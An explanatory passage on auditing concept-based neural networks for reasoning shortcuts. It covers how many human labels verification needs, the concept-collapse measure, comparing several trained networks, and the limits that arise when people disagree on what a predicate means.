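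To check a predicate, the auditor needs examples labelled by people. If the predicate is right on all 300 randomly chosen pictures, the auditor can be 95% confident that it is wrong on less than about 1% of similar ones. Checking all 21 driving concepts this way takes up to 6,300 labels. Those labels still wouldn't cover every situation, because 21 yes-or-no concepts have over two million combinations. The most useful pictures separate concepts that usually lead to the same decision, such as a picture of a pedestrian at a green light.

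A simpler measure, called concept collapse, is the share of possible concept values that the network never uses. A network that outputs only six of the ten digits has a collapse of 0.4. But a network that consistently swaps 0 and 1 has a collapse of zero, so a low value doesn't prove that the concepts are labelled correctly.

Without labels, the auditor can train several networks on the same task and compare the concepts they predict. If no shortcut exists, networks that fit the data perfectly must agree on the concepts, so disagreement is a warning. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all the networks may have learned the same shortcut. A single network's confidence is weaker still, because these systems tend to be very confident even about concepts they get wrong, as Marconato and colleagues note in their survey.

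The survey also describes countrss, a program that can be run before training to estimate how many shortcuts a task allows. A high estimate is a reason to collect labels, though it doesn't show that a particular network has learned a shortcut.

All these checks assume that people agree on what the predicate should mean. They can agree on what counts as a pedestrian, but they may disagree about "suspicious behaviour", and a hidden neuron may not correspond to anything they have a word for. The auditor can still test what happens when such a predicate is true, but can't measure whether its name is accurate.
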